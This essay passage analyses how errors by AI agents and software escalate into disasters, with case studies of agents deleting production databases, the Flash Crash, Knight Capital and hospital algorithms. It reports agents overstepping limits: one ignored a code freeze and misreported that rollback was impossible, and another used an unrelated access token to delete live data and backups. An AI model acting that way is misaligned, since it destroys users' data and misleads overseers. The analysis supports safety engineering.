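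In the random case, code review keeps the grid safe. Suppose the company instead gives a competent agent standing access, which lets it change the grid's settings at any time without fresh approval. The agent sets current limits correctly thousands of times, then enters 9,000 amperes instead of 900. The control software accepts the number because the command is valid and comes from an authorised user. The mistake serves no goal and might not recur if the agent repeated the task, but the line can now overheat.

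An agent that pressed keys at random would almost never type the command. If the command has 20 characters and the keyboard has 40 keys, the chance is about 1 in 10<sup>32</sup>. A competent agent usually types valid commands, so its rare mistakes tend to be valid commands too. It could easily have a one-in-a-million chance of sending a particular wrong one, which would make it 10<sup>26</sup> times more likely to do so than the random typist.

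This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy. It also leaves part of the objection standing. A random error is not aimed at anything, so it will not look for a way round the next obstacle or try again after a repair. To become a catastrophe, it needs help from the conditions in which it occurs. Five of them matter most:

- **Authority:** the agent can affect something dangerous or valuable without fresh approval.
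- **Irreversibility:** nobody can undo the result.
- **Repetition:** the agent acts so often that rare errors become likely.
- **Shared models:** many agents, or an agent and its checkers, make the same error together.
- **Tight coupling:** the fault spreads before anyone can stop it.

A disaster does not require all five. An agent that controls the gates of a large dam could flood a valley with one wrong command, which takes only authority and irreversibility. An agent that wrongly refunds £10,000 would have to repeat the mistake 100,000 times to lose £1 billion, so a loss that large would depend mostly on repetition or shared models.

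### Authority and irreversibility

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much authority people give agents. Researchers used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

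These averages are reassuring, but people seem to give agents more authority as they come to trust them. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had partly replaced approving each step with watching and intervening. That works well when a long job goes wrong slowly, but intervention comes too late when a single command does its damage in a second. Among customers' own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so there was less supervision where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

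The 0.8% figure represents about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is rarely a disaster. But classifying actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. An agent that deletes both a file and its backup destroys the data, even though either deletion alone would be reversible. The figures also cover only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, when about half of all tool calls were for software engineering, so they are a poor guide to what agents may do in a hospital or a control room.

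### Repetition

If an agent makes a serious error with probability $p$ on each action, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ actions is $1-(1-p)^n$. For an error with a one-in-a-million chance, this gives:

| Actions | Chance of at least one error |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A person who makes 20 consequential decisions a day would need about 137 years to make a million, while a popular agent might make that many in an afternoon. An error rate that would be excellent for a person can therefore be unacceptable in software. To keep the chance of any error in a million actions below 1%, the error rate per action would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

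It is also hard to show that an error is so rare. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million would need about 3 million trials in a row without an error, under realistic conditions. Few developers can test a dangerous action that often except in a simulator, and the simulator's inaccuracies may hide the problem.

Repeated errors alone usually cause harm at a steady rate, which gives people time to respond. The harm becomes catastrophic if each error is very severe, if nobody notices the errors, or if many happen at once.

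### Shared models and common causes

Suppose 1,000 chemical plants each run 1,000 batches a year, and software controls every batch. On average, one batch in a million bursts a vessel, which costs £50 million. If the errors are independent, an error at one plant doesn't make an error at another more likely. But if all the plants use the same model and give it the same inputs, any error happens at every plant at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

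| In one year | Independent errors | Common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of bursts | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one burst | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more bursts | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Loss when an error occurs | £50 million | £50 billion |

Both arrangements have the same error rate and average loss. With a common cause, the plants lose 1,000 vessels in a rare bad year but have no accidents in most years, which might persuade their owners that the software is safe.

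Real AI systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and several studies have tried to find out where. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard called Helm, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that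 both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong answer and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two independent models will agree on 53.5% of the questions they both get wrong. Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found may therefore come from the questions. That would help explain the correlation, but it would not make a plant safer, since a situation that misleads every model is itself a common cause of failure.

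Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, then $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this to use the models' probabilities and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions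 seemed to explain little of the rise.

Work from 2026 extends these results from exam questions to decisions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to trade a simulated asset in 64 scenarios. From each model's trades, they removed the part explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of this remainder for one model and $\rho$ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average over $N$ models is

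$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding models shrinks the left-hand term towards zero but leaves the other term unchanged as a floor. Ross and colleagues estimated this floor at 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so a crowd of such traders, however large, would vary about as much as two independent ones. More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, though the evidence for this trend is fairly weak because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation.

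In one simulated market, shared behaviour helped while the traders' information was good. Prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Then the researchers gave every model the same commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. But it shows how one bad input can make many separate traders act like a single large one.

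*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are harder to interpret because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some correlation would appear even if the models shared no flaw.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

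Shared causes of failure also weaken safeguards. Suppose three models check every command, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If they miss independently, one dangerous command in a million gets past all three. If a tenth of each model's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, at least one in 1,000 does. As *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in a row, depends on those safeguards failing under different conditions.

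Two studies provide direct evidence that models overlook errors like their own. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy.

Engineers met the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on each output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment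 with AI agents that used 23 models and three programming languages.

Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Ron and colleagues then ran these programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the failures were independent, this would have happened on about 115. Many of the programs contained the same geometry error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them can be enormous.

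Voting still helped a great deal. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three on 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removed the mistakes of one very bad program, but not a mistake that two members of a group shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit in a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models is worthwhile, but because their failures are related, multiplying their failure rates together would underestimate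 how often they fail at the same time.

### Tight coupling and normal accidents

How far a fault spreads depends on how fast it grows relative to how quickly people can stop it. If a fault doubles in size every minute and operators need 20 minutes to respond, it will have grown about a million-fold by the time they act. If it doubles every hour, it will have grown by only 26%.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made coupling central to the study of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His theory combines coupling with interactive complexity, where parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, contrasts a university with a dam. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A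 dam is tightly coupled but simple, so a failure spreads but people can understand it.

In systems with both properties, small failures occasionally combine in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators, and the problem spreads before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could do the most harm.

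AI agents may well increase both complexity and coupling. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent can accept another's wrong output as valid and build on it. Agents that communicate in ordinary language can express an error in more ways than a form with fixed fields would allow. If they all use the same model, the receiving agent is less likely to notice the error. Agents also tend to lose track of the overall task, so an error can pass through many of them before anyone compares the result with the original request.

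In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its central concepts badly, is wrong in some crucial respects, and gives policymakers little help. Hopkins also argues that attempts to extend the theory really replace it. *Accidents, Normal* itself concedes much of the point about scope. It attributes disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes rather than counting them as true system accidents.

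The entry also explains why catastrophes are so uncommon. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the same potential for harm as Bhopal, but none coincided with everything else that a disaster on that scale requires, such as the wrong wind and an unwarned population nearby. Likewise, the five conditions make a catastrophe from an AI error possible, but one may also require a good deal of bad luck.

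In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson accept that Perrow identified the right properties but reject his pessimism. Their main objection is that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, or adding spare parts and backups. They agree that backups make a system more complicated and sometimes cause accidents, but point out that engineers can also use a less hazardous material, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for instance, is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and required enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake.

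Leveson argues more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system. An engineer can judge how reliable a valve is by examining it alone, but whether it is safe depends on what it connects to. An accident can happen even when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, treated signals from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines too early. On this view, a more accurate model does not necessarily make a plant safer, and may make it less safe if managers remove a safeguard because of the model's good record.

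Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this view to AI and criticise developers for treating benchmark scores, which describe a component, as evidence that a deployment is safe. They also dispute that disasters are freak events, arguing that in many famous cases people knew about the hazard beforehand and their organisations did not act on it. This is a useful correction to the talk of random errors. It is easy to foresee that an agent with unrestricted access to a grid's safety settings will eventually enter a bad one, even though nobody can predict which command it will get wrong.

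The systems view is less helpful for estimating how likely an accident is. An insurer who needs the probability of an explosion still has to estimate failure rates and combine them. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply several small probabilities, get a tiny result and then ignore the risk. As the calculation with three checkers shows, such a result can be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

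### Barriers for each condition

Engineers can limit the damage from errors without foreseeing every one, though the right barrier depends on the conditions. Dulac and colleagues observe that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

| Condition | Barriers | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Narrow permissions that expire; human review of dangerous commands; interlocks, which block an action while conditions are unsafe | Reviewers may approve routine requests without reading them |
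| Irreversibility | Backups the agent cannot reach; a waiting period before deletion; smaller stocks of hazardous material | Nobody can restore a life |
| Repetition | Limits on the number and total value of actions; an automatic halt after an unusual result | One action may be enough |
| Shared models | Different models and sources of data; checks that use no model at all | Different models still share many errors |
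| Tight coupling | Buffers, delays and sections that can run separately | Slack costs time and money |

Removing a hazard is usually better than guarding against it. If the chemical plants made the same product at low pressure, no command would burst a vessel. When a hazard can't be removed, the most useful barrier is often one that fails for different reasons than the model does.

A mechanical relief valve can protect a plant from software errors because it opens at a set pressure whatever the software predicts. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a valve that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. When errors are independent, the valves reduce the chance of a burst at one or more plants from 63% to 0.1% a year. When a common cause sends the same bad command to every plant, all 1,000 valves have to open and on average one fails, so the owners lose one vessel instead of 1,000. A second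 copy of the model, asked to approve the command, might have made the same error and prevented none of the bursts.

The valves must not share a cause of failure. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a single flight because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The agent must also be unable to close the valves or change the pressure at which they open. And someone has to keep testing the valves through years in which nothing goes wrong, although Kroll and colleagues note that organisations tend to undervalue maintenance and leave it out of their risk estimates.

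## Software operations, finance and infrastructure

A company that gives a coding agent the password to its servers may have no automatic safeguard to limit the damage from a mistake, and a broker's safeguards may work too slowly to help. The table is a rough judgement of how far three sectors meet the five conditions.

| Condition | Software operations | Finance | Energy, water and industrial plant |
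| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Often very broad, since one password may open everything | Broad, within limits that brokers must set | Narrow, since AI mostly advises |
| Irreversibility | Low if the company keeps separate backups | Medium, since prices can recover but most trades stand | High, since accidents can kill |
| Repetition | High | Very high | Low for advice, high for automatic controllers |
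| Shared models | Probably high, since many companies use the same few models | Uncertain | Low for models trained on one plant's data, higher for those that vendors build into equipment |
| Tight coupling | High within a company, low between companies | Very high | High |

AI agents have the most freedom in software operations, where companies can usually restore what an agent destroys, and the least in heavy industry, where the damage would be hardest to undo. The largest losses in the cases below were in finance and did not involve AI in the modern sense.

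### Two deleted databases

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, spent nine days using it to build an application. The agent then deleted the application's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

At the time, applications on Replit used one database for both testing and real customers, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. The agent could therefore destroy live records during ordinary development work, and SaaStr reports that it ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned no data. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission, but this was only an instruction in the conversation and nothing on the platform enforced it. The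 Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post from 20 July in which he wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such a service. Seconds later, the agent broke the freeze again.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin nearly gave up on recoverable data because the agent that had deleted it was also advising him on how to restore it.

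In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund. Within 72 hours he announced that Replit would give each application separate databases for testing and live use. Replit's agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. It may still misunderstand the data, but it cannot delete the original through that copy.

The second deletion looked permanent for longer. In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder published an account while the data were still missing. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the deletion happened in four steps:

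1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it found that a login credential did not match.
2. It searched for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses.
3. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, to delete a storage volume.
4. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups.

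The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup that Crane could reach was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the command but disputes some other details. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab lists several kinds with narrower access, but concedes that customers could not easily tell which one to choose. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone. Railway keeps further copies at another site, and Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered all the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) dates the recovery to two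 days after the deletion.

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through its website, but the command the agent used skipped this delay. The danger had been visible for at least eleven days. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume that disappeared on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that the same command deletes data immediately and permanently. This fits Kroll and colleagues' complaint that organisations often know about a hazard before the accident. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

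When Crane asked the Cursor agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a question, so it may be plausible without being accurate. The command the agent ran is better evidence of what happened. If the explanation is right, the agent meant to delete a volume but not the live data, so the loss was an accident by the test of intent.

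Both agents were learned models that optimised in the loose sense of searching for ways to complete a task. The search mattered more at PocketOS, where the agent got round an obstacle by using a token meant for something else. At Replit, it is unclear whether the deletion served any purpose. In both cases the agent had far more authority than its task required, and backups limited the loss.

Neither case came near a catastrophe. A loss of $1 billion would take 10,000 companies losing $100,000 each. An agent working for one small customer could hardly cause that, but an agent with authority over a hosting company's own systems might. An update to a popular model might also cause it, if the update made thousands of agents choose the same destructive command in the same situation. Backups that no agent could reach would prevent most of the damage in both scenarios.

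### Counting similar cases

Other agents have deleted data since. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions one that responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables, and another that deleted a database along with its snapshots. Madden, who writes for a company that makes database tools, blames the tools more than the agents. *Remediation* (Vanlightly) describes a Google agent that deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. Like Replit's agent, it could not repair the damage. AI companies have also disclosed that agents left their test environments and intruded on other systems.

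Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage in real organisations. Cyera selected cases with no attacker involved, which makes the list more relevant to accidents than a general count of AI incidents. The list can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the occasions when agents did the same work safely. Cyera sells software that protects companies' data from AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large number.

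### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell to about 9% below its opening level, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects them.

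According to the findings, the mutual-fund company Waddell & Reed set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the company used a program that tried each minute to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, a sale of that size would usually take five hours, but the program finished in 20 minutes.

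Volume was a misleading guide to how fast to sell that afternoon, though it is normally a sensible one because a busy market tends to have more buyers. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that may hold a contract for only seconds, and they soon sold the contracts on. Each resale added to the volume without adding a lasting buyer. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the program responded to the higher volume by sending more sell orders.

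A simple calculation shows how such a loop can grow. If each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times within a minute, counting the first sale, it adds $m$ to that minute's volume. The program then sells $0.09m$ extra contracts in the next minute for each contract it sold.

- If $m$ is 5, a sale of 1,000 contracts leads to 450 more, then about 200, and the effect dies away.
- If $m$ is 12, the same sale leads to 1,080 more, then 1,166, and the sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

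The change comes at $1/0.09$, or about 11. The real market was far more complicated, and the loop may never have reached that point, but even a weaker loop makes the program sell faster than its users would expect. This is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because using volume to control the sales changed what the volume meant.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the futures then fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 pm. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares to match, which spread the fall to the stock market. In one period of about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compared this to passing a hot potato.

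At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through (IFM, 2011). The futures hit their lowest price of the day when trading stopped, and then began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong, but it let new buy orders arrive before the next sale. The exchanges later cancelled many trades in individual shares that had been made at absurd prices, which reversed some of the remaining damage.

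The selling program followed a fixed rule and did no searching, so it was neither a learned model nor an optimiser. It resembled a system with an incomplete objective only in that its rule left out price and time. Some of the high-frequency programs may have been optimisers. The failure lay in the interaction between programs that each did roughly what their owners wanted, so the crash is a good example of tight coupling but a poor one of optimisation.

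The importance of the large sale is disputed. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed points out that it was one of about 250 firms trading the contracts during the sell-off, and that the price rose during its sale. The second point is fairly weak, because the sale continued through the fall and part of the recovery. But the program aimed for only 9% of the volume, and traders were already nervous about European government debt, so the program can't have been the whole cause.

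Deliberate manipulation may also have contributed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures by placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to placing such orders. His conduct was misuse rather than an accident, but the feedback between the programs drove prices to levels that hardly anyone wanted.

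### Knight Capital's old code

The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 through an ordinary software fault. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its programs split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

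On the morning of 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server with this switch on. The old code started and, without its counter, kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per customer order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

Knight missed several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At the average rate, the positions would have passed the limit within about a second. Staff relied on a screen that gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While they looked for the cause, technicians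 removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, turning one server's fault into a common-cause failure.

The old code simply repeated an instruction, with no optimiser or learned model involved. Knight still met the conditions of authority, repetition and tight coupling, and it could not simply undo its trades. Its loss was almost half the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The case supports the premise that a small error can do enormous damage under certain conditions, but it is not evidence that optimisation makes such errors more likely.

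The Knight case also suggests that the best protection need not depend on the kind of software. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would stop a faulty trading agent as well as a faulty script. The SEC had required brokers to have such controls since 2011. Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that they were adequate, but the review never considered a malfunction in the program that later failed. After an earlier accident, in which a trading desk mistakenly used test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight made only changes that would prevent the same mistake.

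### Models that trade alike

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and react in the same way during a crisis, which would make the shock worse. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators in different countries, had published a similar warning in November 2024. Both warnings concern a possible future, and neither the Flash Crash nor Knight's loss shows what would happen if many firms traded with similar learned models. Ross and colleagues provided some experimental support for the warnings when they misled every model in a simulated market at once.

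The safeguards that worked in 2010 might do less against this kind of failure. A five-second pause helps if other traders are ready to buy when the price looks too low, but if most traders use models that misread the same news, few buyers will appear and the selling may resume. A longer halt would give people time to notice the mistake, but they would have to be willing to overrule their own models while prices were falling. Limits on each firm's losses could make the fall worse, because firms that reach their limits at the same time may all have to sell.

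Trading firms keep their models secret, so it is difficult to know how similar the models are. Even firms with different suppliers may share errors. A regulator could test for this by giving several firms' systems the same invented crisis and comparing their trades, much as Ross and colleagues did.

### Where AI controls machinery

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as opening a dam's gates or a chemical plant's valves. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in these systems. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery.

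| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors, motors and other field devices | These devices supply data for AI models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models detect faults, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process | Models warn operators of early signs of trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
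| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents improve office work and analyse data |

Language models typically sit at the top two levels, far from the machinery, and most of the models at levels 2 and 3 only advise. The main exception is the local controllers at level 1, where a model can act on the process directly. In 2022 the Japanese firms Yokogawa and JSR announced that they had gone further and let an AI system trained by reinforcement learning control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Such a system is both an optimiser and a learned model, so it could in principle combine the errors of both.

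The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control unless a person is involved. They state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they can invent plausible information and partly because a problem with an AI system that controls machinery can get worse before operators notice it. The agencies also warn that AI may make cascading failures more likely by linking actions more tightly.

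The agencies recommend that operators send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent way back in. An agent outside the network could still recommend a limit of 9,000 amperes instead of 900, but it could not enter the number itself. The agencies also recommend keeping conventional automation or manual control ready to take over when a model's results fall below a set standard. That works only if staff still know how to run the plant without AI, and the agencies warn that staff may lose those skills.

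Advice can also cause accidents. Suppose a generator is about to fail on one day in 1,000, and a model detects 95% of these cases but also raises the alarm on 2% of ordinary days. It will produce about 21 false alarms for each correct one, and operators may well start to ignore it. The agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults for a similar reason. Their worked example of a model that predicts generator failures lists only the risk of replacing equipment too early, but a missed failure could be much worse.

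Operators may also acquire AI without planning to, because vendors increasingly build it into their devices. If one vendor supplied the same model to hundreds of plants, the plants would all share its errors. The agencies advise buyers to ask vendors how their products use AI and to insist on being able to turn it off. But the guidance is voluntary, so it is not evidence of what operators do.

The guidance names no accident that AI caused in a power grid, waterworks or factory. This is only slightly reassuring, because the agencies were giving advice rather than investigating accidents. Such an accident could also be hard to identify. Investigators might record a human error if an operator acted on a bad forecast, or an equipment fault if a trained model in a local controller misjudged a load. Concern about this sector therefore rests on how much damage a wrong command could do and whether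 operators limit AI's authority.

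## Medicine, transport and weapons

A wrong decision by a doctor, a driver or a missile crew can kill, so these sectors always meet the condition of irreversibility. The other four conditions largely determine how many people one error can harm.

| Condition | Hospital software | Driverless cars | Weapons and early warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Usually low, since staff decide | High, since the software drives | Formally low, but a crew may have only a minute to overrule the software |
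| Repetition | Very high | Very high | High for sensors, which run constantly |
| Shared models | High, since hundreds of hospitals use the same products | Very high, since a whole fleet runs the same software | High within one type of weapon |
| Tight coupling | Low between patients | High within a car, low between cars | Very high between nuclear powers |

Doctors, drivers and soldiers also make fatal mistakes, so software that kills people may still be an improvement if it kills fewer than they did. But a lower average death toll does not rule out a catastrophe, because the software's errors may happen all at once.

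### A health score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. This care is expensive, so the hospitals use software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product through the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

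The product was a learned model that used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their costs the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% by predicted cost and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile. Picking from the top of a list is a very weak form of optimisation, and the model ran no search.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, perhaps because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients from both groups, Black patients would have made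 up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%.

Spending was a poor proxy for need, and the resulting error was systematic. The model would give the same patient the same score every time, so repeating or averaging its predictions could not have exposed the fault.

Doctors made the final choice of patients but corrected very little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. A doctor who considers one patient at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only in the totals.

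The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The case Obermeyer and colleagues studied matters here mainly because of its scale. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers did not count deaths or compare the software with doctors choosing unaided, who might have been just as biased. But if giving places to the wrong patients caused one death for every 100,000 people scored, a rate chosen purely for illustration, that would be 2,000 deaths a year, spread across so many hospitals that no single one would be likely to notice.

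### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. The model was a simple regression whose learned coefficients were fixed, so it did not optimise anything in use. Staff decided what to do about each alert.

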